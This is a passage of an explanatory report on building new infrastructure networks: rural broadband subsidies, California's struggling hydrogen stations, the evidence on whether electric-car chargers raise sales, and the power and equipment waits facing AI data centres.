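Dense housing was a major reason broadband spread quickly in South Korea. Nearly half of homes were in apartment blocks, so one cable to a basement could reach a hundred or more households, and the copper wires inside were short enough for fast DSL. The first operator, Thrunet, used cables that belonged to the national electricity company. Thrunet became insolvent in 2003 because rivals had cut prices and it had borrowed heavily, but the service continued, as it had after the long-distance fibre boom.

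American electric cooperatives are the more useful comparison for sparse areas, since they serve places that private power companies left out in the 1930s. More than 200 had fibre projects by the early 2020s. A cooperative already owns its poles and the right to use the route, whereas an outside company has to apply to attach fibre, pay to rearrange the existing wires, and then pay rent. The cooperative can also use the fibre to monitor its own substations and meters, so the first miles are useful before any household subscribes.

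Suppose a cooperative can cut the cost of fibre from $40,000 a mile to $20,000 by hanging it on its own poles. Three subscribers per mile could still repay $14,000, so the grant needed falls from $26,000 a mile to $6,000. If the cooperative's electricity business pays $6,000 a mile for its own use of the fibre, the cooperative needs no grant.

Most cooperatives face harder conditions. Many took federal money, and those that started first probably had the best finances or the densest territory. Old poles may be too weak or too crowded for another cable, and the Michigan cooperative with the $60 million award is burying its fibre. The Arkansas cooperative that gave up part of its RDOF award shows that owning poles doesn't guarantee a project will pay for itself.

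### When the line passes but nobody subscribes

Governments mostly count the homes that could buy broadband. By the FCC's count, about 93% of Americans lived where a company offered fast fixed service at the end of 2022. In a Pew survey the following year, about 80% of adults said they had broadband at home. Some of those without it manage with a phone, some see no need for it, and others can't afford the monthly bill.

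This matters to builders as well as to the people offline. In the sparse-mile example above, the grant left the company with a $14,000 loan, and $30 a month from each of three subscribers was just enough to repay it. If one of them cancels, the company collects only $60 towards a $90 payment. A construction grant therefore can't protect a rural network from a later fall in subscriptions, just as building cheap telephone lines did not keep farmers paying for them after 1920.

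The federal government also tried subsidizing customers. Its Affordable Connectivity Program took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of low-income households, and about 23 million had enrolled before the money ran out in mid-2024. Such a subsidy needs funding every year, which makes it much harder to sustain politically than a grant for cable. According to POTs and PANs' *Broadband Shorts September 2026* (2026), witnesses told a Pennsylvania House committee in August 2026 that keeping households connected would be the state's next big broadband challenge. They expected changes in federal law to raise families' other costs in 2027.

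### Whether satellites make rural fibre unnecessary

A satellite network costs about the same to run whether homes are a hundred metres or ten kilometres apart, while the distance between homes makes rural fibre expensive. But homes in the same area share the capacity of the satellites overhead, so service slows as more of them join. Older satellites caused long delays because they orbited far away, but those of Starlink and Amazon's rival service, Leo, orbit low enough for video calls.

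Michigan's awards, described in *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved* (Clark, 2026), allow a rough comparison of what satellite and fibre cost the government. SpaceX and Amazon won about $36 million between them to serve 12% of the state's nearly 198,000 locations, or about $1,500 per location. The other locations, nearly all on fibre, cost the government an average of about $5,100 each, more than three times as much, and the companies are adding money of their own. But low-orbit satellites last only about five years, so their owners must keep launching replacements, while buried fibre can work for decades and carry more data when its owner changes the equipment at each end.

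Panelists on a podcast from Community Networks, which campaigns for locally owned networks, objected that nearly a million locations would get worse and more expensive satellite service instead of fibre. In Texas, complaints about the number of satellite awards helped bring about the freeze. The panelists' objection is strongest where homes are fairly close together. At ten homes per mile, the fibre in the example costs $4,000 a home, which looks reasonable for a line that should last a generation. At one home per mile it costs $40,000 a home, which almost no improvement in speed would justify.

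Satellites also weaken the case for building fibre, though they don't replace it. A family with an adequate satellite connection has less reason to switch when fibre arrives, so the fibre company can expect fewer subscribers per mile and needs a larger grant. The upgraded Berlin–Hamburg railway reduced the value of a maglev in the same way.

By early December 2026, after months of contract disputes with state broadband offices, SpaceX had declined the BEAD grants it had won and wanted to serve the locations at no cost, according to a Broadband Breakfast headline. The satellite contracts in Michigan were to run until 2040. If SpaceX serves the same homes without contracts, the states will save money but may have no way to enforce a speed or a price.

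## Hydrogen fuelling for cars, 2004 to 2026

A hydrogen car needs a public station from its first day, whereas home broadband could start on wires that most houses already had. The car makes its own electricity in a fuel cell, which combines hydrogen with oxygen from the air and emits only water. Its driver can't refuel at home or switch to petrol when the pump is broken, so the car has almost no value without a network of stations. California has been trying to build one since 2004. It had 42 open stations in October 2026, and carmakers had sold or leased only 233 hydrogen cars in the United States in the first eight months of that year.

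### What a hydrogen station has to do

Petrol is a liquid at ordinary temperatures, so a petrol station needs little more than an underground tank and a pump. Hydrogen is a very light gas. A kilogram of it holds about as much energy as a gallon of petrol but takes up some 12 cubic metres at ordinary pressure. A station therefore has four jobs:

1. Take delivery of the hydrogen, which usually arrives by lorry, either as compressed gas or as a liquid at about -253°C.
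2. Compress it to more than 700 times atmospheric pressure, the pressure at which cars store it.
3. Chill it to as low as -40°C, because the gas heats up as it rushes into the car's tank and a quick fill could otherwise overheat the tank.
4. Dispense about five kilograms in a few minutes, while adjusting the flow to the temperature and pressure.

A fault at any of these steps can close the pump. A battery-car charger needs no fuel deliveries and has few moving parts.

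Officials at first expected stations to be cheap. In January 2004, the Los Angeles Times' *Governor Pushes for ‘Hydrogen Highways’* reported an estimate of $250,000 to $500,000 each. A later state plan put the figure at about $1 million, according to ENN, an environmental news site. The state's *Joint Agency Staff Report on Assembly Bill 126* (Crowell and Acharya, 2025) estimated that 71 more stations would cost $213 million, or $3 million each, and take 14.2 years to build. Newer stations are much larger, which explains some of the increase.

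Stations also took a long time to open, with a median of about four years for those that won state money in 2010 and about three for those in the 2016 round. Builders had to find a site, get permits and an electricity connection, and then show that the pump could fill cars safely.

### The forecasts and the outcome

Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger promised a "hydrogen highway" of 150 to 200 stations by 2010, according to Scientific American's *California Planning for Alternative Fuel Highway*. Toyota, Nissan and Honda pledged to put 50,000 hydrogen cars on the road by the same year. Alan Lloyd, who ran the state's environmental agency, told ENN of the plan, "if you build it, they will come." By April 2008 the programme had produced no stations, and California had 175 hydrogen vehicles, nearly all in government fleets, according to *Hydrogen fueling stations stall in Calif* (2008).

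The state tried again with a 2013 law that set aside up to $20 million a year until at least 100 stations were open. The law also required the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, to forecast the number of hydrogen cars each year. The board surveys carmakers about their planned sales. It published its first forecast in the *Annual Evaluation of Fuel Cell Electric Vehicle Deployment* (2014), when the state had 125 hydrogen cars. The table compares the board's forecasts with later counts.

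| Forecast made in | Cars forecast | Cars counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 6,650 by the end of 2017 | 4,411 in April 2018 |
| 2014 | 18,500 by the end of 2020 | 10,127 a year later |
| 2018 | 23,600 in 2021 | 10,127 at the end of 2021 |
| 2018 | 47,200 in 2024 | 14,415 in September 2024 |
| 2022 | 34,500 in 2025 | 14,128 in April 2025 |
| 2022 | 65,600 in 2028 | Carmakers now expect 16,210 |

The 2018 forecasts came after an unusually good year, in which stations opened nearly on schedule. The board's *2018 Annual Evaluation of Fuel Cell Electric Vehicle Deployment* also discussed an industry vision of a million cars and 1,000 stations by 2030.

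The board noted in its *2022 Annual Evaluation of Fuel Cell Electric Vehicle Deployment* that carmakers' forecasts had historically exceeded sales. It could have corrected for this. The number of cars in 2021 was 43% of the 2018 forecast. Applying that percentage to the new forecast of 34,500 cars for 2025 gives about 14,800, close to the actual 14,128. For 2028 the same method gives about 28,000, still far more than carmakers now expect. Correcting for past errors worked well while the market was growing, but it could not predict that the market would start to shrink.

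Forecasts of station numbers were wrong even a few months ahead. In June 2022 California had 60 stations, including four out of service. Developers expected 79 by the end of the year and the board's staff thought 70 more realistic, but the actual number was 63. Developers also planned to reach 176 stations by 2026, although about 66 of those had no address yet. In October 2026 California had 55 stations, fewer than in June 2022, and 13 of the 55 were out of service.

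### Stations that opened but did not work

By September 2025 the state had allocated $174 million to stations for cars, according to the next year's edition of the report, *Joint Agency Staff Report on Assembly Bill 126* (Dwedari and Acharya, 2025). Fifty stations were open, and another 11 had been out of service for more than 30 days, many for over a year. If all 61 had worked, they could have fuelled 58,900 cars, more than four times the 14,128 on the road that April. That number had dropped by about 300 in a year, the first recorded fall.

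Station availability averaged 63% over the year to June 2025, counting closed stations as zero. Having several stations nearby protected drivers less than this average would suggest, because stations that share a supplier fail together. One supply disruption had closed 13 stations in southern California by November 2024, and another closed 21 in February 2026. If stations failed independently, a driver with one nearby would find it out of action 37% of the time, a driver with two would find both out 14% of the time, and a driver with three would find all three out 5% of the time.

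The average price of hydrogen also more than doubled, from $14.95 a kilogram in spring 2022 to $35.47 in spring 2025. Because a fuel-cell car is about 2.5 times as efficient as a petrol car, this was like petrol going from $6 a gallon to more than $14. Filling an empty tank could cost $180. The board's *2025 Annual Evaluation of Fuel Cell Electric Vehicle Deployment* describes a loop in which high prices led people to drive less, so stations had lower sales to cover their operating costs and prices stayed high.

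Daily hydrogen sales fell from a peak of 7,651 kilograms in late 2022 to 4,224 in spring 2025. The 2025 figure is 0.3 kilograms per registered car, less than half the 0.7 that officials assume when they estimate how many cars a station can serve.

### Plenty of capacity, few cars

| Region | Cars, April 2025 | Cars the open stations could fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Greater Los Angeles | 9,065 | 32,964 |
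| San Francisco Bay Area | 3,032 | 18,051 |
| Sacramento | 1,251 | 563 |
| San Diego | 540 | 1,732 |

These capacities assume that the open stations never break down. Even at 63% availability, the Los Angeles stations could have served more than twice as many cars as the region had, yet it lost 318 cars in a year. Sacramento gained 216 despite having one small, old station. Toyota had also sharply cut the price of its Mirai for new buyers in California, so the car's price was not the only thing deterring people.

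A network can have spare capacity and still be inconvenient. Research cited by Yeh suggests that drivers stop worrying about a new fuel when it has 10 to 20% as many stations as petrol. California has about 8,000 petrol stations, so it would need at least 800 hydrogen stations. At $3 million each, these would cost $2.4 billion, but public and private investors together had committed about $298 million. Planners tried to reduce the number needed by concentrating stations where likely buyers lived, but the programme was probably still too small to test whether a convenient network could pay for itself.

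### How natural-gas cars differed

Drivers who converted a petrol car to natural gas could usually keep the petrol tank, so they could still drive where natural gas was not sold. They also saved money on fuel. Yeh compared eight countries and found that governments that succeeded with gas cars, such as Argentina's, typically kept gas 40 to 50% cheaper than petrol. In 2025, by contrast, hydrogen cost Californians roughly three times as much as petrol for the same distance. Cheap fuel alone did not guarantee success, though. The use of gas cars collapsed in New Zealand and grew slowly in Canada.

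There were about 570 gas vehicles per station worldwide when Yeh wrote, compared with about 280 hydrogen cars per open station in California in 2025. To show why the number of vehicles per station matters, the calculation below spreads the $3 million cost of a hydrogen station over ten years, ignoring interest and grants.

| Use of the station | Kilograms sold a day | Construction cost per kilogram |
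|---|---|---|
| California's average in spring 2025 | 84 | About $10 |
| 570 cars using 0.7 kg a day each | 399 | About $2 |
| Average open station at full capacity | 762 | About $1 |

Busier stations could have cut the price by about $8 a kilogram, and by more once staff and repairs are included. The hydrogen itself, its delivery and the electricity for compressing it would still have to become cheaper. We can't tell from these figures whether California faced a start-up loss or a permanent one.

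### Why the builders left

Shell had won state funding for up to 51 station projects. In 2023, before it had started construction on any of them, it asked the state to cancel the agreement, according to the board's *2023 Annual Evaluation of Fuel Cell Electric Vehicle Deployment*. In February 2024 it permanently closed seven stations it was running, which left San Francisco with none. Toyota offered affected drivers rental cars. Iwatani, a Japanese gas company, cancelled 12 planned stations and gave up $21 million in grants. The oil company Phillips 66 turned down an award for four stations.

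Developers blamed inflation, unreliable equipment and a fall in the price of the state's clean-fuel credits. California requires fuel sellers to reduce the carbon emissions of their fuel, and sellers of dirtier fuels have to buy credits from sellers of cleaner ones. A hydrogen station could earn credits for unused capacity as well as for fuel it sold, so the scheme paid part of the start-up loss. But the price per credit fell from about $200, when the state launched its 2019 grant round, to about $48 in June 2025, mainly because of a growing supply of credits from biodiesel. Two developers said they were waiting for the price to recover before building more stations.

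The state then offered $10 million for new stations in Sacramento and San Francisco counties, where Shell's departure had hurt drivers most. Three companies applied, but none proposed a new station. The only successful applicant, FirstElement Fuel, was set to receive $1.5 million to finish three stations that the state had already funded.

The Sacramento figures may explain the lack of interest. The area had 688 more cars than its one station could serve, but a large modern station, like the one Air Products had just cancelled nearby, could serve about 2,300. The extra cars would use only about 30% of its capacity, and two other stations due by 2028 would compete for the same drivers.

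### Germany, Japan, South Korea and China

Dwedari and Acharya collected figures from other governments in 2025. The Chinese figures are for 2024, and station counts outside California include stations for lorries and buses.

| Place | Cars | Lorries, buses and other commercial vehicles | Stations | Vehicles per station | Public money for stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 14,128 | 275 | 61 | 236 | $294 million |
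| Germany | 3,026 | 263 | 75 | 44 | $150 million |
| Japan | 8,479 | 512 | 151 | 60 | $952 million |
| South Korea | 36,033 | 1,524 | 215 | 175 | $1,050 million |
| China | 509 | 9,289 | 274 | 36 | Not reported |

The number of stations rose by 23 in a year in South Korea but did not rise in Germany or Japan. Germany put no new public money into stations in 2024, although the number of hydrogen vehicles there grew by about 35%. Japan is the clearest evidence that building stations first doesn't lead people to buy the cars. Its government has spent over three times as much as California, but Japan has about a quarter as many vehicles per station. South Korea has the most cars but has also spent the most public money per person, so its lead doesn't show that hydrogen cars can spread without heavy support.

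### The supporters' case and the move to lorries

The Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership, whose members include carmakers and station builders, reports in its *Webinar Recap* (2026) that operators added staff and better equipment, and that availability reached 90 to 95% by the end of 2025. It attributes most of the closures remaining in October 2026 to February's supply failure rather than faulty pumps. It puts September availability at 87% for the 42 open stations. But drivers cannot refuel at a closed station whatever the cause, and counting the 13 closed ones as zero, as the state does, gives about 66%, only slightly better than the year before.

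FirstElement Fuel has also cut its hydrogen price from $36 a kilogram to between $25.99 and $29.99. The partnership attributes the cut to Toyota taking a management stake in the company. The new price is still equivalent to more than $10 for a gallon of petrol.

Supporters now hope that lorries will provide the hydrogen sales that cars did not. A lorry takes 40 to 80 kilograms per fill, compared with one to five for a car. At 60 kilograms each, about 70 lorry fills a day would have matched all the hydrogen that California's cars bought in spring 2025. Lorries that return to the same depot need only one station, so a single fleet can be an anchor customer. Fuelling is also quick. In a test with a US government laboratory, Toyota filled a lorry with a range of up to 450 miles in about eight minutes, according to the partnership's *Toyota Hits Eight-Minute Fill for Heavy-Duty Hydrogen Trucks*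 (2026). About 95% of China's hydrogen vehicles are commercial, which gives this strategy some support.

Builders, too, are more interested in lorries than in cars. California offered $45 million for hydrogen stations in 2026 and received 20 proposals seeking $140.4 million, according to the partnership's *California Energy Commission Proposes $12.8 Million for Three Hydrogen Refueling Projects* (2026). On 3 December the partnership reported that the state had chosen three, all for commercial fleets. Their stations must work 95% of the time and run for at least six years, conditions that address the failures of the car network. But developers had planned 176 car stations too, and most never opened. To reach the partnership's vision of 70,000 hydrogen lorries by 2035, the number on California's roads would have to grow by about 76% a year from 139 at the end of 2024.

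Battery cars, which most owners can charge at home, have meanwhile taken nearly all of the market that hydrogen cars were meant to share. Hydrogen cars made up less than 1% of the 2.2 million zero-emission cars and plug-in hybrids sold in California by mid-2025. The state's plan for 2026–27 gives $15 million to hydrogen fuelling and $48 million to car charging, according to the partnership's *California Energy Commission Approves $95 Million to Expand ZEV Infrastructure* (2026). Toyota is keeping the Mirai on sale for 2027 despite poor sales, partly to collect data for commercial vehicles, as Heptinstall (2026) reports in *Is the 2027 Toyota Mirai the last chance for hydrogen?*

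## Charging for electric cars, 1900s and 2008 to 2026

Americans were buying electric cars before 1900 but had almost stopped by the 1920s, partly because the grid had spread too slowly. When carmakers tried again around 2008, nearly every house in a rich country had a socket, so a battery car could be useful before anyone built a public station for it. This was never true of a hydrogen car.

### The first electric cars

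In 1900 petrol cars made up only about 20% of American car production, and electric and steam cars made up the rest, according to *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, a Scientific American article by the economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen. Electric cars were quiet and needed no hand crank to start, but petrol cars dominated within a decade.

Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, found that early electric cars cost more on average mostly because they were luxury models. Among cars of similar performance, prices were about equal, and by the 1910s the average electric car could go about 90 miles on a charge. The study tested the usual explanation for the decline of early electric cars, that they cost more and performed worse, with data on more than 36,000 passenger car models that American firms made between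 1895 and 1942. Taalbi and Nielsen matched the models to local conditions, including roads, petrol supplies and electricity generation, and estimated how these affected each maker's choice of engine.

Electric car makers tended to be in counties where electricity had arrived early and generating capacity was growing fast. Heavy batteries also made the cars hard to drive on dirt roads, which kept them in cities. Petrol needed infrastructure too, but shops could sell it in cans, and a driver could carry a spare can into the countryside.

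According to *Q* (2021), an account of the study in the magazine Anthropocene, Taalbi and Nielsen then estimated what would have happened if the country had reached the electricity supply of 1917 or 1922 by 1902. Electric cars would probably have become the main kind, especially in cities. In the commentary *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, Bakker (2021) puts their possible share at 68–79% if the grid had developed 20 years earlier. Taalbi and Nielsen think the most likely outcome would have been a split, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside.

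City life may explain some of that estimated effect, because counties with early electricity were also more urban and their residents probably made shorter trips. Even with an earlier grid, petrol cars would still have benefited from Ford's mass-produced Model T and the electric starter. Chicago provides a partial check, because Samuel Insull's company had given it an unusually good electricity supply. Taalbi and Cermeño (2023), in *Electrifying Chicago*, found that electric cars, and especially electric trucks, lasted longer there than in similar cities, partly because of that supply. They eventually disappeared from Chicago too, so a good local grid was not enough to keep them in use while the rest of the country bought petrol cars.

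### Why the second start was easier

Governments funded research into both battery and hydrogen cars from the early 1990s, and in the 2000s most carmakers favoured hydrogen. Dugoua and Dumas studied why neither kind reached the market for so long, and they describe a worldwide chicken-and-egg problem. Carmakers share suppliers and sell in many countries, so none wanted to commit to a technology that the others might reject.

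The deadlock ended because demand for laptops and phones paid for better lithium-ion batteries and the factories that made them. Around 2008, carmakers' battery patents surged while fuel-cell patents declined, and around 2010, governments in the main markets began to support batteries and charging stations.

| | Battery car | Hydrogen car |
|---|---|---|
| Where the first buyer refuels | At home | Only at a public station |
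| Existing network it can use | The electricity grid | Almost none that reaches drivers |
| Who else paid to improve the main component | Phone and laptop buyers | Hardly anyone |
| Effect of a broken public station | A detour on a long trip | Possibly no fuel at all |

Dugoua and Dumas conclude that governments should support every part of a new system at once, because hydrogen cars failed for lack of ways to produce and distribute the fuel. Japan heavily subsidised hydrogen stations, but they are little used, which suggests that such support would not always be enough.

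Home charging makes an electric car valuable even without public chargers, but it also raises the number of cars that a public station needs to break even. Suppose a fast-charging site costs $100,000 a year to own and run, excluding electricity, and earns a margin of 25 cents on each kilowatt-hour it sells. It has to sell 400,000 kilowatt-hours a year to break even. A driver who uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year and charges mostly at home might buy 700 of them in public, so the site needs about 570 such customers. Drivers who cannot charge at home would buy all 3,500 in public, so the site would need only about 114 of them.

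### Tesla and Better Place

Tesla dealt with this by treating chargers as a cost of selling cars. It opened its first six Superchargers, fast chargers for its own customers, in California in September 2012, a few months after deliveries of its Model S began. Owners charged at home for daily driving, so the company could put its stations along highways instead of in every neighbourhood. By early 2014, about 70 stations were enough to cross the United States. Early buyers had reason to believe Tesla's promise of more stations, because the company needed them to sell cars to long-distance drivers.

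Better Place, which Shai Agassi founded in 2007, also planned the cars and the infrastructure together, but failed. Its stations would swap an empty battery for a full one in about five minutes, and drivers would pay a subscription for the batteries and electricity. The company raised about $850 million and opened a few dozen stations in Israel and Denmark. It had agreed with the carmaker Renault on 100,000 cars by 2016. When Better Place filed for bankruptcy in May 2013, fewer than 1,500 were on the road, so investors had put in more than $550,000 per car.

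Only one model, Renault's Fluence Z.E., could use the swap stations, because no other carmaker built compatible cars. Fluence owners could charge at home, but the car went only about 100 miles on a charge, so they depended on swapping for longer trips. Each station also needed a stock of spare batteries that fitted no other car. Tesla's cars went more than twice as far on a charge, so the company could start with fewer charging stations.

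Battery swapping can work on a larger scale. Nio, a Chinese carmaker, has built more than 3,000 swap stations, but its cars can also use ordinary fast chargers, and the company lost money every year through 2024.

### Do more chargers sell more cars?

Operators build chargers where people already own electric cars, so finding the two together is weak evidence that chargers increase sales. To measure that effect, economists look for something that affects the number of chargers in a place but has no direct effect on which cars people buy there.

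*The market for electric vehicles* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2017) used quarterly data from 353 American metropolitan areas between 2011 and 2013 to estimate how charging stations affect electric-car sales. Supermarket car parks are convenient charging sites, so areas with many supermarkets should gain more chargers than others when installation speeds up across the country. The study therefore combined the number of local supermarkets with the national growth in chargers, and found that 10% more stations led to about 8% more electric-car sales. The federal tax credit of up to $7,500 per car accounted for about 40% of sales in those years, but the same money could have raised sales more than twice as much if the government had spent it on stations.

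Springel fitted a model of car buyers and charging station builders to Norwegian registrations from 2010 to 2015. Every 100 million kroner ($12.4 million) spent on stations led to 1,423 extra electric cars, compared with 502 for the same sum spent on lowering car prices. That is about $8,700 of public money per extra car for stations and $24,700 for price cuts.

Price subsidies nevertheless accounted for over 90% of Norway's extra electric cars. The subsidies were mainly exemptions from taxes that could add half or more to the price of a petrol car. Springel's figures imply that the country spent about 4 billion kroner on them and only about 126 million on stations. The high return on stations therefore comes from a small budget, and at higher spending price subsidies have the advantage. In her simulations, a mixture then beats either subsidy alone. She found a clear effect only for subsidies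 to ordinary chargers, as her estimate for fast chargers was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### The first charger in a Norwegian town

van Dijk, Delacrétaz and Lanz (2022), in *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision*, looked at Norway more closely, using all 422 of its municipalities from 2010 to 2017. They picked out 64 that had no public chargers in 2010 and then installed either one station or several within a year. For each, they built a comparison from municipalities that never installed any, weighted so that their earlier electric-car registrations closely matched those of the municipality in question.

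| Time since the first station | One station | Several stations |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5.4% more electric cars (1.7 cars) | 8.0% more (1.9 cars) |
| Two years | 21.7% more (8.0 cars) | About 46% more (13.8 cars) |

The percentages are large because the towns had so few electric cars. The gains also varied widely, and the median one-station municipality had gained fewer than four cars after two years. When the three economists applied the same method to places that had installed no stations, about 12% of them showed a gain at least as large as the one-station average at two years. Only 5% showed a gain at least as large as the average for several stations, which makes that result harder to attribute to chance.

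Across all municipalities, van Dijk and colleagues used public parking spaces where the American study had used supermarkets. They estimated that 10% more stations raised sales by 2.2% in a municipality with the average of three stations, and by about 5.4% in one with 22. Because 10% of 22 stations is far more than 10% of three, one extra station raises sales by about 7% where there are three and by about 2.5% where there are 22. Adding stations also raised sales more than adding plugs at existing ones, which suggests that drivers want to know a charger is nearby.

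A plain comparison of stations and sales in the same data showed no effect. The positive result depends on the assumption that parking spaces influence car purchases only through chargers. That assumption is reasonable but hard to prove, and the supermarket measure has the same weakness.

### Where the results conflict

German studies mostly find that adding chargers increases electric car purchases, but they disagree about how much. Sommer and Vance (2021), in *Do More Chargers Mean More Electric Cars?*, found that the effect grows with population density. They estimated that 10% more ordinary charging points led to 5.4% more purchases, according to Clean Energy Wire. Illmann and Kluge, who used monthly registrations by postcode from 2012 to 2017, found only a small long-run effect and concluded that drivers care more about charging speed than about the number of chargers.

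The largest claim for stations comes from the World Bank's *If you build it, they will come*, which covers 13 countries from 2013 to 2020. It reports that spending on charging stations was four to seven times as effective as purchase subsidies, and that shifting all $43 billion of those subsidies to stations would have tripled the sales that money produced. The second estimate assumes that stations would remain as effective at many times the actual spending, and Springel's simulations suggest they would not. Shanjun Li, an economist at Cornell, is an author of both the World Bank article and the 2017 American study, so the two are not fully independent.

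In *How to support EV adoption*, a simulation of California's car market, whether it is better to subsidize chargers or cars depends on how fast the cars are assumed to improve. Other work suggests that the two subsidies may reinforce each other. Burra, Sommer and Vance (2024), in *Policy complementarities in the promotion of electric vehicles*, found that chargers in Germany raised sales more when subsidies for cars were higher. *A Tale of Two Investments* (2025) reports that a denser charging network in California made purchase rebates more likely to win buyers who would not otherwise have chosen an electric car.

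One American study had a contrary result, but its evidence is weak. In *Evaluating the Relationship of EV Charging Station on the Uptake*, Azhar (2024) used federal charging grants to predict station numbers in 310 counties and found no clear gain in electric cars and a slight fall in plug-in hybrids. His data end in September 2023, but the first grant-funded station opened that December. His registration data also come from Washington State's licensing department, which would miss most cars bought elsewhere.

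### China, Europe and the United States

The sales shares below are for 2025 and the charger figures for the end of 2024. All are rounded and include plug-in hybrids.

| | Electric share of new cars | Public charging points | Electric cars per public point |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About half | 3.6 million | 9 |
| Europe | Over a quarter | 1 million | 14 |
| United States | About a tenth | 0.2 million | 32 |

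China had about 4.7 million public charging points and 15 million private ones by the end of 2025. The ranking fits the idea that more chargers lead to more electric car sales, but China also has much cheaper electric cars, and many more Americans have a driveway to charge in. In Norway, where the tax advantages lasted longest, almost 96% of new cars in 2025 ran on batteries alone.

The end of the United States' tax credit for buyers on 30 September 2025 then provided a test of how price affects sales. Battery cars made up about 10.5% of sales in the quarter before the deadline and under 6% in the quarter after it, although the number of chargers kept growing. Many buyers had hurried to beat the deadline, which exaggerates the drop. Anderson (2026), in *Stop and go*, a magazine for infrastructure investors, reports that the charging market has become uneven, with building still fast in parts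 of Asia.

### The slow American highway programme

Congress created the National Electric Vehicle Infrastructure (NEVI) programme in November 2021 with $5 billion for fast chargers along main roads. Stations had to be within a mile of a designated highway and about 50 miles apart, supply at least 600 kilowatts, and serve all brands of car. The first opened in Ohio in December 2023. By spring 2025 fewer than 100 were operating.

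Like the rural broadband grants, the money passed through a chain of approvals. Each state had to write a plan and get federal approval, and most could not invite bids until the final technical standards came out in February 2023. Many state transport departments had never bought a charger. A 600-kilowatt station can draw as much power as 500 average American homes, so builders often had to wait for the local utility to install a new transformer. The equipment also had to meet rules on American manufacture.

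In February 2025 the Trump administration suspended the states' plans. In June a judge ordered it to release money to 14 states that had sued, and in August the Transportation Department issued looser rules. Companies opened about 18,000 fast-charging ports in 2025, most of them without NEVI money, so the programme's delays did little to slow the network's growth overall. The delays mattered more on quiet highways, where private companies have less reason to build because a station may not attract enough drivers to pay for itself.

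Subsidies can work faster when the process is simpler. *Powering Up a Slow Charging Market* (2022) found that California counties that adopted subsidies for charging stations had 36% more stations two years later than they otherwise would have.

### One plug, and whether it works

The European Union standardized its plugs early, with a 2014 directive that set one connector for ordinary charging and another for fast charging. American carmakers used two rival fast-charging plugs, Tesla's and CCS, for a decade. Tesla had the larger fast-charging network and kept it closed to other companies' cars, as Katz and Shapiro would have predicted.

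In November 2022, Tesla published its plug design for others to use. Ford and General Motors adopted it in mid-2023, and nearly every other carmaker selling in the United States had followed by early 2024. Tesla had a reason to cooperate because it could not win the federal grants with stations that served only its own cars. It also gained paying customers for chargers it had already built.

Charger reliability was poor at first but has improved. Researchers who tested the San Francisco Bay Area's non-Tesla fast chargers in early 2022 found only 72.5% of the connectors working. In a national survey, the share of owners who had recently visited a public charger and failed to charge fell from 19% in 2024 to 14% in 2025. The two measures differ because a driver can also fail to charge when a working station is full.

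Drivers also need to know before they set out whether a charger works. Asensio, Buckberg and colleagues found in *Charging Uncertainty* (2025) that only 32.9% of the stations beside six major American interstates showed their live status on PlugShare, a popular app. One stretch of 1,308 miles had no live data. They predict that universal live data would add eight percentage points to the electric share of new-car sales in 2030, but only if chargers also became more reliable and drivers trusted the data, so the effect of the data alone must be smaller.

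### Germany moves from subsidy to market

Germany went further than most countries in paying for both chargers and cars, and then in trying to stop. In the early 2010s, local energy companies, many of them owned by town councils, built much of the charging network when it could not cover its costs. From 2016 the government and carmakers paid buyers of electric cars a premium. It cost about €10 billion over seven years and went to 2.2 million cars, or roughly €4,500 each, according to *From Jump-Start to Phase-Out* (2025). The article, from the National Centre for Charging Infrastructure, a state body that advises on these policies, reports that the premium had little effect at first, partly because there were still too few chargers.

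The German government also provided about €5 billion for charging. Its grants produced many chargers but left gaps, because operators chose the sites. It therefore invited companies to bid for about 1,000 fast-charging sites in places it chose, and offered up to €1.9 billion to build and run them for at least eight years. Germany had 100,000 public charging points in late 2023.

A budget crisis abruptly ended the buyers' premium that winter. Sales of battery cars fell by 27% in 2024, then rose by 43% in 2025 to slightly more than in 2023. There were about 180,000 public charging points by late 2025. Operators kept building through a bad year for sales, which suggests that most of the network had passed its threshold. This evidence is imperfect, because some of the new points came from the state's own tender and from grants it had already approved.

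Operators can also expect customers who buy more electricity. *Regional Charging Infrastructure Requirements in Germany Through 2030* (2020), from the clean-transport research group ICCT, forecast that a smaller share of electric car owners would be able to charge at home as people without their own parking space bought the cars. Those drivers buy most of their electricity at public chargers, so each one brings a station as much business as several early buyers. In January 2026 the German government announced a new premium for electric car buyers, this time limited by household income.

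## Power and computing sites for AI, 2022 to December 2026

An AI data centre, a building full of specialised chips, can be worth building for a single customer, whereas a charging station needs hundreds of drivers to pay for itself. Demand for these data centres rose sharply after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Users already had phones, computers and internet connections, so they only had to wait for more computing capacity.

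Like Edison's Pearl Street station, a data centre can earn money even if nobody builds another one. It can also open in stages. Builders measure its size by the power it uses. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The largest AI site running in September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

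### What a site needs, and how long it takes

Most of the waits below come from *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026). Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the industry to investors. The building time is an estimate by the energy research firm Currence, reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* by Patrizio (2026).

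| What the site needs | Typical wait in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Building | 12 to 18 months |
| Transformers and other heavy electrical equipment | Over a year, and three to four years from some manufacturers |
| Air permit for an on-site power plant | Almost a year, and still undecided, in the New Mexico case below |
| New gas turbines | Three to six years |
| Grid connection | Seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas |

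The grid connection takes longest where the local network is crowded, and turbines are usually next. The lower figure for turbines comes from Siemens Energy, whose executives told analysts that lead times were three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The higher figure comes from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie (cited in EconoTimes 2026, *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity*).

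Lead times for chips and memory vary because large buyers reserve supply in advance. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

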